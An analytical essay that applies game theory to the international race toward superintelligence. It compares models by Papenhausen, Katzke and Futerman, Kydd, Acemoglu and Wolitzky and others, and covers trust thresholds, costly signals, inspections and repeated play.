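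Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in their model of two firms that race or pace themselves with safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, so α and β correspond roughly to G and L. From a tie at the safety threshold, both firms do better if they pace together forever than if they race together forever, provided the effective hazard, a measure of the disaster rate in a race, is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress. The more each firm loses from its rival's progress, the lower the hazard at which joint pacing becomes better. Suppose, for illustration, that safety advances at half of full speed and α is 12 percent a year. Joint pacing is then better once the hazard reaches 5 percent a year if β is 2 percent, or 1 percent a year if β is 10 percent.

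The model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) changes from one game to another in the same way. In a single round, a player earns 2.4 by being unsafe against a safe rival, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 by being safe against an unsafe rival, which makes the round a deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of disaster over the whole race. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, two players who are always safe earn more in total than two who are always unsafe, even though being unsafe still earns more in each round taken alone.

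### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer, so the fact that many people are racing does not prove that racing is in their interest. People who favour racing often say that everyone would like to stop but no one can risk it. At a meeting that the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI held in October 2026, some participants called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors, a prisoner's dilemma, and others disagreed.

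*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by the philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen, gives this argument a simple mathematical form. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence cannot work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but a superintelligence acts as soon as it exists, so a country that held back from building one would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50 percent.

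Papenhausen replies with a game that has the same four outcomes as the one above, except that winning is exactly as good as losing is bad. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when doom is unlikely and becomes an assurance game when the probability of doom passes a crossover point, G/(G + D) in the notation used here. Ash's 50 percent would be right only if doom were exactly as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the crossover is at 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 percent. Above the crossover, two sides that trust each other have no incentive to break an agreement, so the problem becomes assurance and verification.

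The crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose or on who is likelier to win a mutual race. A rival's victory, however terrible, therefore can't by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, which answers the most common argument for racing. But the crossover does depend on G, so Papenhausen's claim that doom is plausibly 99 times worse than winning is good is an assumption about motive as well as about doom. It fits the status-quo player, whose ratio is 100, but not the moderate revisionist, whose ratio is 5, or the strong revisionist, whose ratio is 2.

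A footnote considers the case where the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing. The game then becomes deadlock when risk is low enough. Papenhausen says that little of interest follows, because the crossover stays where it was. That is true of the crossover, but deadlock is much worse than a prisoner's dilemma for anyone trying to negotiate a treaty, because neither player wants the enforceable agreement that both would welcome in a prisoner's dilemma.

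### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It starts from two assumptions made by those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed. It then argues that these same assumptions imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

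One danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. A state could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the technology, in which case there would be no reason to race; if they didn't know about the project, which is unlikely for one so large; or if they thought they could win themselves, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. A system that could defeat any military would also be catastrophic if it escaped control, and a decisive lead probably requires AI to improve so fast that safety methods could not keep up. Finally, whoever controlled such a system would hold overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed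 to protect.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, but their printed matrix shows a different game. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10 and mutual defection gives each 1. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, a player that cooperates against a defector receives 2 and the defector receives 0. Each player then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. This contradicts their text, in which each side should defect if the other does. Swapping the two unequal payoffs, so that a lone cooperator receives 0 and a lone defector 2, produces the game they describe. The mistake is almost certainly a slip and does not affect their argument.

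The assumption about motive matters much more. Katzke and Futerman model states as defensive realists, which seek security rather than expansion, because advocates of racing usually justify it as self-defence. In the notation used here, this assumption sets G close to zero. They also treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case equal to human extinction, which makes L equal to D. A state with those values has an enmity of 1, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model it would race as recklessly as the wolf with nothing to lose. But if both sides can hold back and each trusts the other, neither builds if there is any risk of catastrophe. This is why Katzke and Futerman need only a "non-negligible" probability of catastrophe and take no position on how likely loss of control is.

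Without defensive realism, a non-negligible probability of disaster is not enough to make a competitor hold back. The probability must exceed G/(G + D), which is 16.7 percent for the moderate revisionist and 33.3 percent for the strong one. A 10 percent chance of losing control, the figure Katzke and Futerman use in an example, would restrain neither. If war and domestic tyranny each added an independent 10 percent chance of an equally bad disaster, the total would be 27 percent, enough to restrain the moderate revisionist but not the strong one. The trust dilemma can therefore persist when competitors are revisionist, but only if their ambitions are limited and the dangers are large.

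Ambition also changes what counts as a danger. A leader who wants to rule without checks may see the concentration of power at home as a gain, which moves it from D to G. Even *The Manhattan Trap* contains mixed evidence for purely defensive motives. To show why America's rivals might feel threatened, it quotes Dario Amodei's proposal that democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". Such lasting superiority would be a large gain over the present situation, whatever the reasons for wanting it.

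### Changing the payoffs one at a time

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma they think racing advocates have in mind, then change its payoffs in three steps. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
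| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first step of the argument is that racing makes several separate catastrophes more likely, including takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment would directly address only the first, and laws and institutions need time to address the others. Much safety research also involves finding out when a system is dangerous, which is little help to a developer that can't stop. These problems lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Whether a player races against a restrained rival depends on the payoffs for racing alone and for mutual restraint, and neither has changed. The argument would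 be stronger if the same dangers also reduced the payoff from racing alone, since a lone racer that hurries can cause a disaster too.

In the second step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, equal to the payoff from mutual restraint. They reason that AI may advance so steadily that only a very large lead would give a decisive advantage. Rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the project, and a sudden explosion of capability might leave no human in control of the winning system. For a revisionist, this is the most important step because it reduces G. Someone who wants to dominate others has less reason to race if coming first would not bring domination.

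The last step raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, because states that cooperate could share safety research, prevent misuse and lower the risk of war. The result is an assurance game. Mutual restraint is now better than the status quo, but how much better it must be to persuade a state to hold back depends on the state. The moderate revisionist expects 8 from racing alone at a 10 percent risk, so benefits of cooperation worth more than 8 would be enough to persuade it, while the strong revisionist would need more than 35.

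Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider only national self-interest. They say the most common motive for racing is fear that an authoritarian state will use a decisive advantage to dominate the world, but national interest can also include ambition, and their first matrix gives a lone racer a higher payoff than the status quo. They don't ask how their argument would change for a state that valued domination more highly. They also take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. They argue that a state's restraint makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. That is true of opponents that race out of fear, but not of a moderate revisionist at 10 percent risk, which gains by racing against a restrained opponent.

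### One revisionist and one status-quo player

Most of these models give both players the same payoffs, but real rivals may want different things. Suppose that a moderate revisionist faces a status-quo player and p is again 10 percent. The revisionist races whatever it expects its rival to do. The status-quo player knows this, so it races too and gets −14.05 rather than the −19 it would get by holding back. The revisionist gets −5.5, and both players would have preferred 0.

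A single revisionist is therefore enough to start a race. The status-quo player can't prevent it by proving its own peaceful intentions, because a revisionist that fully believed the proof would still gain 8 by racing.

The result depends on both players choosing at the same time. Suppose instead that the revisionist must choose first and in the open, and that the status-quo player can still join the race on equal terms. The status-quo player will then match the revisionist's choice. Holding back gives either type of revisionist 0. Racing gives the moderate revisionist −5.5, so it holds back, and gives the strong revisionist 8, so it races. A rival's visible readiness to respond can therefore restrain a player in a prisoner's dilemma but not one in deadlock.

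### When a second racer adds to the danger

So far the risk has been the same whether one player races or both do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares this case with one in which each racer adds its own risk. A player gains 1 from starting its own recursive self-improvement and nothing from its rival's, and each process causes expected damage r to each player. If the damages add up, a player expects 1 − r if it races alone, 1 − 2r if both race and −r if only its rival races.

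When r is 1/4, both players race and are better off than if neither had. When r is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 3/2, each player does best by holding back, whatever the other does, because starting the process does a player more harm than good. If the damages are not additive, so that two processes are no more dangerous than one, an r of 3/2 gives an assurance game. Each player then holds back if the other does, but races if the other races, since the danger is there anyway.

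Because the prize is always 1, r measures danger relative to what a player stands to gain. For the three example players at 10 percent risk, the expected loss from disaster divided by the expected gain from racing alone is about 11 for the status-quo player, 0.56 for the moderate revisionist and 0.22 for the strong one. In the version where damages add up, these values mean that players who agree completely about the danger can face different games. The status-quo player is in the game where everyone holds back, the moderate revisionist is in the prisoner's dilemma, and the strong revisionist is in the game where both gain from racing.

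Conitzer says that the value of a rival's success could be positive or negative without affecting the argument. That value doesn't change a player's best choice in any of these games, but it can change whether the players regret the result. If a rival's success lowered a player's payoff by 1, a mutual race at an r of 1/4 would be worth −1/2 instead of 1/2, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of the other side would then give both players a reason to want an agreement, though it would not be what started the race.

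In the mixed pair, the extra danger from a second racer helps the revisionist by deterring the status-quo player. If the revisionist races alone, the risk is 10 percent and the status-quo player expects −19. Joining the race is worse than that for the status-quo player if it raises the risk above about 15 percent. Two projects that each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster would produce a combined risk of 19 percent, and the status-quo player would expect −22.6 from joining. The revisionist would race even if the status-quo player did, since it would expect −15 from racing and −19 from standing aside. The status-quo player therefore stands aside, and the revisionist races alone and expects 8.

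Two status-quo players who faced the same 19 percent probability of disaster if both raced would both hold back without needing to trust each other, since neither would want to join a race that the other had started. Papenhausen calls this possibility Harmony and says it could arise if a loser's misaligned AI, not only the winner's, could cause doom. This extra danger leads two cautious players to hold back, but it also lets a revisionist win unopposed against a cautious player. Standing aside still lowers the probability of disaster for everyone, from 19 to 10 percent.

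Conitzer illustrates the assurance game with two tenants who enjoy lighting candles in a shared house. The house may be so flammable that a single candle would burn it down. Neither tenant would light a candle if living there alone, yet both may do so, because refraining doesn't help a tenant whose neighbour lights one. Conitzer's best explanation for this outcome is habit. The tenants used to light tiny, harmless candles, and when only large ones are available, each still expects the other to continue. Similarly, developers who pushed ahead with weaker AI may expect everyone to push ahead with recursive self-improvement. This kind of race can occur without a revisionist, and either tenant would stop if the other did.

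### How leaders see the stakes

All these results depend on how the players themselves see the payoffs, and a leader may care little about most of the harm from a disaster. This indifference matters most when the leader is also ambitious. Suppose that leaders count only a tenth of the damage, so that D is 10 instead of 100. At 10 percent risk, racing alone is worth −0.1 to the status-quo player, so it still slightly prefers to hold back if its rival does. The moderate revisionist expects 17 from racing alone and 3.5 from a mutual race, so it now prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, and its prisoner's dilemma has become deadlock.

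Leaders may also have personal reasons to hurry. A commenter on Papenhausen's post observed that superintelligence could allow an individual decision-maker to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. That would greatly increase G and reduce what the leader has to lose. Papenhausen answered that government officials do not consider life extension, though the heads of AI laboratories may. The commenter expected both groups to consider it once they took superintelligence seriously enough to worry about extinction.

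At the other extreme, *The Manhattan Trap* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, so for him D was far greater than L. Katzke and Futerman's realist state regards the two as equally bad, and their argument does not require states to share Compton's concern for humanity.

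Some leaders may deny the risk altogether. Each player acts on its own estimate of p, and when that estimate is low enough, the difference between the types disappears. Even the status-quo player will race against a restrained rival if it believes the risk is below 1 percent. Papenhausen points out that most heads of Western AI laboratories have acknowledged a real danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the probability of doom is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "probably non-negligible". Believing that the danger is real is enough to restrain someone with little to gain, but these statements do not show that a more ambitious leader puts the risk above 17 or 33 percent, or applies the same estimate to their own laboratory as to everyone else's.

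A status-quo player may also value the status quo at less than 0. If it is in decline, it might expect to lose 10 even if nobody builds the technology. It then prefers racing alone (−9.1) to mutual restraint (−10), and mutual restraint to a mutual race (−14.05). This puts it in a prisoner's dilemma, and it behaves like a moderate revisionist although it wants only to avoid decline. A rival's promise to hold back would not satisfy it, because it would still be declining, but a settlement that halted the decline might.

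Others believe the status quo is already lost because somebody will build the technology regardless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Papenhausen quotes, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because the incentive to break out would be too great. Katzke and Futerman show how this belief can lead even a purely defensive state to race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that if it does not build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. If it considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it will build, because building is the smaller risk.

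In that example G is zero, and the United States would stop if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 percent. No such change of belief is possible in a model where someone always wins. The finding in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, that the size of the catastrophe deters nobody, therefore holds only if the race is inevitable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that it was not, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers openly released many advanced models. They warned that a state could cause a race by preparing for one in the mistaken belief that its rival was bound to race.

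## When neither side knows what the other wants

Rivals in an AI race rarely know each other's motives for certain. A status-quo player that holds back keeps the present situation if its rival also prefers the status quo, but loses the race if its rival is a revisionist. Its choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be a revisionist.

### Does a race need a revisionist?

Schweller argued in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that states seeking only security would have no reason to fight, so competition must come from states that want more, or at least from the belief that such states exist. If such a state does exist, its neighbours are right to fear it, and Schweller held that this is not a security dilemma either, because the conflict is genuine.

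Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, replied that uncertainty about one another's motives is enough to make states compete in a security dilemma, even if none of them is predatory. A state may still fear a rival that it knows wants only security, because the rival might attack to make itself safer. For that fear to end, the rival would also have to know that it has nothing to fear. Glaser did not think that uncertainty justifies assuming the worst, which Jervis had said states tend to do. A state that has learned nothing new about its rival has no reason to think worse of it, and always preparing for the worst leads to policies that are too provocative.

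A large first-mover advantage can also start a race when neither side is a revisionist. Two status-quo players who know each other's motives perfectly are still in an assurance game, in which each races if it expects the other to. If holding back alone means certain defeat, as it does in the two-player game used here, a small doubt about whether the other side will hold back may be enough to start a race.

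### The trust threshold

The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned this argument into formal models in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In these models, some states are security seekers, which cooperate if they expect the other side to, and others are expansionists, which prefer to exploit a cooperative rival. No state can be sure which kind it faces. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and security seekers cooperate when they trust each other enough.

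The payoffs of the two-player game show how much is enough. Let t be the probability that the rival holds back.

- If the rival races, racing too is better than holding back by F = (1 − p)(G + L)/2. This is the fear term.
- If the rival holds back, racing is worse than holding back by K = pD − (1 − p)G. This is the cost of racing alone.

A player therefore holds back if tK is at least (1 − t)F, which means

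t ≥ F/(F + K).

For the status-quo player at a 10 percent disaster risk, F is 4.95 and K is 9.1, so the trust threshold is 35 percent. It will hold back even if it thinks its rival has a 65 percent chance of being a revisionist, provided that a status-quo rival would hold back. F + K is the player's loss from a mutual race compared with the status quo. The suspicion it can tolerate is therefore its loss from racing alone divided by its loss from a mutual race, here 9.1/14.05.

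The table keeps G at 1, D at 100 and p at 10 percent, and changes only the loss from defeat.

| Loss if the rival wins (L) | Trust threshold | Most suspicion the player can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (status-quo player) | 35% | 65% |
| 24.25 (frightened player) | 56% | 44% |
| 50 | 72% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 2% |

A player that thinks its rival is as likely to race as not will hold back if L is 10 and race if L is 50, but no value of L raises the threshold to 100 percent. Greater ambition, represented by a larger G, raises the fear term and also reduces the loss from racing alone, which reaches zero when G is about 11. Above that, no amount of trust is enough to make the player hold back. Ambition also raises the threshold below that limit: with G at 5 and L at 10, it is 55 percent, about the same as the frightened player's.

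In 1978 Jervis listed the conditions that favour cooperation: small gains from exploiting others, small losses from being exploited, a damaging conflict, and an expectation that the other side will cooperate. The threshold shows how these trade off against one another. A higher shared risk of disaster lowers the trust that the status-quo player needs, from 56 percent at a 5 percent risk to 15 percent at a 25 percent risk, because racing needlessly becomes much worse. At the higher risk, even the moderate revisionist is in an assurance game, with a threshold of 53 percent. Whether it counts as an expansionist in Kydd's sense therefore depends on the technology as well as on what it wants.

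When neither side knows what the other wants, a rival is harder to understand. Acharya and Ramsay depart from Kydd's model by making states uncertain about the strategic fundamentals rather than about each other's preferences.

The threshold concerns what a rival will do, and a rival that wants only security may still race because it distrusts the other side. Suppose everyone knows that player A is a status-quo player, but A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is a revisionist. This is above A's threshold of 65 percent, so A races. Even if B is also a status-quo player and fully trusts A's motives, it knows what A believes, so it expects A to race and races too.

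The advantage of moving first matters as much as suspicion of the rival. In the model so far, a player that holds back while its rival races is certain to lose. Suppose instead that it can notice the rival's project and join late, with a 40 percent chance of winning. Trusting a rival that races then lowers its chance of winning by only 10 percentage points compared with racing from the start, and the trust threshold falls from 35 to 10 percent. For a player with an L of 50, the threshold falls from 72 to 34 percent.

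### Moves that a rival misreads

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, use the same basic game, with "normal" players who have assurance preferences and "bad" players who always act aggressively. In the simplest version, their limit on mistrust is again 65 percent for the status-quo player and 28 percent for a player with an L of 50. They then let one player move first and the other respond to what it sees.

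Restraint is easier to start when the players move in turn and the second player always sees the first move correctly. A player that races first can expect any kind of rival to race in return, so it gains nothing by surprise. The status-quo player can open with restraint at up to 74 percent suspicion instead of 65, and the more frightened player, with an L of 50, can do so at up to 58 percent instead of 28. These gains shrink as the second player becomes more likely to mistake restraint for racing, and they disappear when the chance of a mistake passes 26 percent for the status-quo player and 42 percent for the more frightened one.

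Such mistakes could be common in an AI race. Chinese military researchers who studied AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, even though AlphaGo was a private company's research project. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite this as a warning that a rival may believe a government is behind a laboratory even where the links between them are weak.

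Better intelligence produces fewer false alarms but makes each one more convincing, so it does not always reduce the harm they do. Suppose a player begins with a 10 percent suspicion that its rival is a revisionist, and then sees what looks like racing. If restraint is mistaken for racing 10 percent of the time, the suspicion rises to 53 percent. The status-quo player can still hold back at that level, but the player with an L of 50 cannot. If such mistakes happen only 2 percent of the time, the suspicion rises to 85 percent, and both race.

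Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that repeated encounters correct these errors if the errors are public. When both sides know that a move was misread, the misread player understands why its rival has turned hostile, and it keeps showing restraint until the rival sees it correctly. Two normal players eventually settle into lasting cooperation.

Private errors can have the opposite result. If A holds back but B wrongly sees a race, B races in the next round. A doesn't know about B's mistake, so it takes B's race as evidence of bad intentions and races too, which is what B expected. For two players with an L of 50, an initial suspicion of 30 percent and a 10 percent chance of misreading, one error in the opening round is enough to make both race in every later round. Neither side learns anything more, because a normal player and a bad player now behave the same way.

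Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar divergence over Taiwan. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary said that American policy had not changed but China's had. China's defence minister replied that Taiwanese separatists and outside forces were trying to change the status quo. When each side thinks it is defending the status quo, each will see the other's response as an attempt to change it. Glaser describes a version of this mistake that democracies may be prone to. A democracy that believes its openness has already proved its peaceful motives will see no innocent reason for a rival to respond to its arms, so it will take the response as a sign of greed.

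In a third version of the repeated game, players remember only their rival's latest move. Conflict then comes in cycles. After enough rounds, a player realises that an old accident could explain the hostility just as well as a bad rival could, so it tries restraint again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, who fought repeatedly from 1851 and agreed to share power in 1957 while still led by hardliners.

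With the same numbers as before, two players would try again every 5 rounds. If misreadings were ten times rarer, at 1 percent, they would wait 38 rounds, because each misreading would seem stronger evidence against the other player. The share of rounds in which somebody races would fall only from 26 to 17 percent. This contradicts Kydd's view that "tragic" spirals between two security seekers are a small part of real conflict and become rarer as information improves. His view holds if the players meet once, but it may not if they meet often and forget how their quarrel began.

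The comparison with AI has limits. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's players care only about the present round, and they always survive to play another. In an AI race, a decisive victory or a disaster would leave no later round in which to correct a mistake. The model is more relevant to the years of tests, announcements and chip purchases before such an outcome.

### Gestures that a revisionist would not copy

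A player can't earn trust just by saying it is trustworthy, because a revisionist would say the same. It needs a costly signal, an action that a revisionist would be unwilling to take. The main result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) is that reassurance works when trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd used the theory to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West at the end of the Cold War.

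In Kydd's reassurance game the players meet twice, so a player can earn trust for the second round by holding back in the first. The two-player game can be extended in the same way by adding a small trial before the main race. Suppose every payoff in the trial is a fixed fraction of its size in the main race, and both players survive the trial. Suppose also that status-quo players have an L of 50, and each side thinks there is an 80 percent chance the other is a moderate revisionist. In a single race, neither would hold back at that level of suspicion.

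In a trial before the main race, status-quo players can risk restraint as long as the trial's stakes are no more than 39 percent of the main race's. If a rival exploits them, they lose something but know to race next time. A moderate revisionist must choose between racing in the trial, which reveals its motives, and holding back so that it can race against an unsuspecting rival later. It prefers to race at once if the trial's stakes are at least 22 percent of the main race's. Between 22 and 39 percent, each player's conduct therefore reveals what it wants, and two status-quo players can then hold back in the main race.

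A smaller gesture would not expose a revisionist, because a revisionist would copy it and wait for the main race. A revisionist also has more reason to pretend when the rivals trust each other more, because it is more likely to face a rival it can deceive. If each side thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the other is a revisionist, the trial's stakes must be at least 63 percent of the main race's to expose one.

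Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, emphasises that such signals are dangerous for the sender, because a state that proves it is harmless usually makes itself more vulnerable to any rival that isn't. Jervis expected the security dilemma to ease when defence is both stronger than attack and easy to distinguish from it, but Montgomery argues that these conditions do not make reassurance easier. If defence is stronger, greedy states will choose defensive weapons too, so choosing them shows little about motives and a peaceful state must make large concessions to stand out. Montgomery thinks states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments to see whether benign players can find signals that are costly enough to be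 credible but not too costly to risk.

The effect of reassurance also depends on the motives of the state receiving it. Glaser calls a state "greedy" if it wants to expand for reasons other than security. He treats greed and insecurity as separate, so a state may have both, either or neither. In the notation used here, greed raises G and insecurity raises L. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) applies the distinction to American policy towards China and Russia. If they are greedy, the standard advice is to deter them by strengthening military advantages and showing resolve. If they are insecure, the same measures may frighten them into competing harder.

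Glaser argues that unilateral concessions to a greedy, secure state are always a mistake, but that a concession to a greedy, insecure state may reassure it more than tempt it. The race game supports the second claim only when the shared danger is high. At a 25 percent disaster risk, a guarantee that removed the moderate revisionist's fear of defeat would lower its trust threshold from 53 to 43 percent. At a 10 percent risk, the revisionist would race against a restrained rival with or without the guarantee.

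### Signals in an AI race

Patell and Guest give the fullest account so far of how a leader in AI could signal its intentions. In their scenario, the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a rival that expects to be overrun might attack first. The United States wants to prove that it would not use its advantage to threaten other states' survival. Others doubt that such proof is possible. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them".

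Ordinary costly signals fail in Patell and Guest's model. Suppose the leader tries to show that it is peaceful by spending a large sum now, regardless of what it does later. An aggressive leader would spend the same sum, because it gains even more from avoiding an attack. It avoids a war now and gets to dominate its rival afterwards. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the peaceful one. Committing to pay in instalments has the same weakness. In terms of the trial race, the coming prize is so large that almost any earlier test is too small to expose a revisionist.

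Patell and Guest find more promise in penalties that apply only if a leader breaks its word. If the penalty is larger than the gain from domination, even an aggressive leader will show restraint. The penalty need not reveal the leader's motives, because it makes them matter less. But making it large enough is difficult. Voters may not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won, and other countries may be unable to punish a state that dominates them all. Financial penalties that seem huge today might also be trivial to an economy transformed by AI.

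Motives can change too. In the model, a rival that trusts today's leader still has to consider the chance that a peaceful government will turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival stays at peace only if that chance is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being overrun. If it would lose 30 from war and 100 from being overrun, a 31 percent chance that the government turns aggressive is too high for the rival to stay at peace.

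These results suggest asking whether a revisionist could send a given signal in an AI race with little sacrifice and then wait. A revisionist could clearly do this with a declaration. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and the G7's Hiroshima process as minimal pledges that great-power rivalry has stripped of ambition. Reporting under the Hiroshima process is voluntary, so no country has to hold back its own industry.

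Publishing safety work takes more effort than making a declaration, but a revisionist has good reasons to do it, since it also wants its AI to work as intended and would also suffer in a disaster. Patell and Guest make this point about research on getting models to follow their developers' specifications, which is already in the interest of developers and governments. Safety work may still be worth publishing, but it reveals little about what its sponsor would do with a safe and powerful system. It can even make trust harder to achieve. If it cut the disaster risk from 10 to 5 percent, the status-quo player's trust threshold would rise from 35 to 56 percent. Competitors can also learn what is within reach from warnings about dangerous capabilities, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) is named for the possibility that such warnings speed rivals up.

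A slowed release is a better signal of commercial restraint than of political restraint. A company that wants revenue gives some up when it delays a product. A player that seeks a decisive advantage loses much less, because it can keep training and using the system in private, and secrecy may even help it. Rivals would learn more from a delay in development, but that is harder to observe.

Capping the computing power used for training slows development, as long as the cap covers every large project. A revisionist could still accept a cap while it was behind, or while it stockpiled chips and improved its algorithms, and then abandon it. Accepting a cap is therefore weaker evidence of a player's intentions if the player could lift it quickly. Patell and Guest suggest an arrangement that would be harder to abandon, in which a country keeps many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control and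 uses them remotely. If the country broke its commitments, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The country could use its chips for as long as it kept its commitments, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. However, an aggressive country might send forces to recover the chips, and the threat of losing them would deter it only if it valued them more than the victory it could win by breaking its commitments. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

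Thorough inspections hurt a revisionist more than a status-quo player, because a revisionist with a hidden project would lose the project, while an honest player would lose only some secrets. To be thorough, inspectors would have to establish that the systems they know about are harmless and that no others exist, which might mean tracking a large share of a country's computing power. They would also have to check that nobody altered a system after inspection, since anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can easily remove many safeguards. A peaceful player in the lead might refuse inspections because inspectors could pass its methods to a competitor. Refusal is therefore weak evidence of revisionist aims, and acceptance is strong evidence of peaceful ones only if cheating would be hard to hide.

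Patell and Guest are more optimistic once they drop the assumption that everyone expects the United States to gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. A rival that doubts such an advantage is possible, or expects to catch up later, needs only enough reassurance to keep fear from driving it to attack. Several weak measures together might provide that. Patell and Guest mention writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications of AI models, appointing officials with records of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Some of these could backfire, because new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons are close.

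A signal can also be useful without revealing anything about motives. A revisionist might admit inspectors in bad faith and expel them when it was ready to race, but the expulsion would be a warning. If the warning came early enough for a rival to join the race with a 40 percent chance of winning, a player with an L of 50 would need only 34 percent trust, instead of 72 percent, to hold back.

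## Repeated play, decisive victory and preventive attack

A revisionist that would cheat on a one-off agreement may keep an agreement if its rival can punish it later for cheating. AI companies and governments compete over one model after another, so a player that races ahead in one contest usually faces the same rival in the next. The rival can then punish it, unless the first contest decided the whole competition.

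### How much patience a revisionist needs

Suppose the two-player game repeats indefinitely, for smaller stakes each time, and both players survive every round. Each follows a strategy called grim trigger, holding back until the other races and then racing in every later round. Let w be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is 1 if the player cares about both equally and 0 if it ignores the future.

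A player that always holds back gets 0 forever. A cheat gets T, the payoff from racing alone, in one round and M, the payoff from a mutual race, in every round after that. In total, cheating is worth T + wM/(1 − w). If M is negative, the punishment outweighs or equals the gain when

w ≥ T/(T − M).

The weight on the next round must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the payoffs from cheating and mutual racing. Shrinking every payoff by the same proportion leaves this ratio unchanged, so the rule holds for small and large contests. The table applies the rule to players with an L of 10 and a D of 100 at a 10 percent disaster risk.

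| Gain from winning (G) | Racing alone (T) | Mutual race (M) | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (status-quo player) | −9.1 | −14.05 | none |
| 20 (moderate revisionist) | 8 | −5.5 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 17 | −1 | 0.94 |
| 50 (strong revisionist) | 35 | 8 | no weight is enough |

The threat of later punishment therefore matters only when G is between about 11 and 32. Below 11, a player does not want to cheat a rival it trusts. Above 32, it prefers a mutual race to the status quo, so threatening one does not deter it. A cleverer strategy would not help, because a mutual race is the worst outcome a rival can force on a player that is free to race.

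Within that range, repeated play lets a status-quo player restrain a revisionist that it could not restrain in a single contest. Its threat to race is credible because it too would rather race than hold back when its rival is racing.

The revisionist's own fear of defeat makes the threat more effective. The gap T − M equals (1 − p)(G + L)/2, the fear term from the trust threshold, so a larger L lowers the patience required. A guarantee that cut the moderate revisionist's L to zero would raise the weight it must place on the future from 0.59 to 0.89. A greater shared danger lowers the required weight. At a 25 percent disaster risk, even the strong revisionist is in a prisoner's dilemma, and a weight of 0.56 is enough to restrain it.

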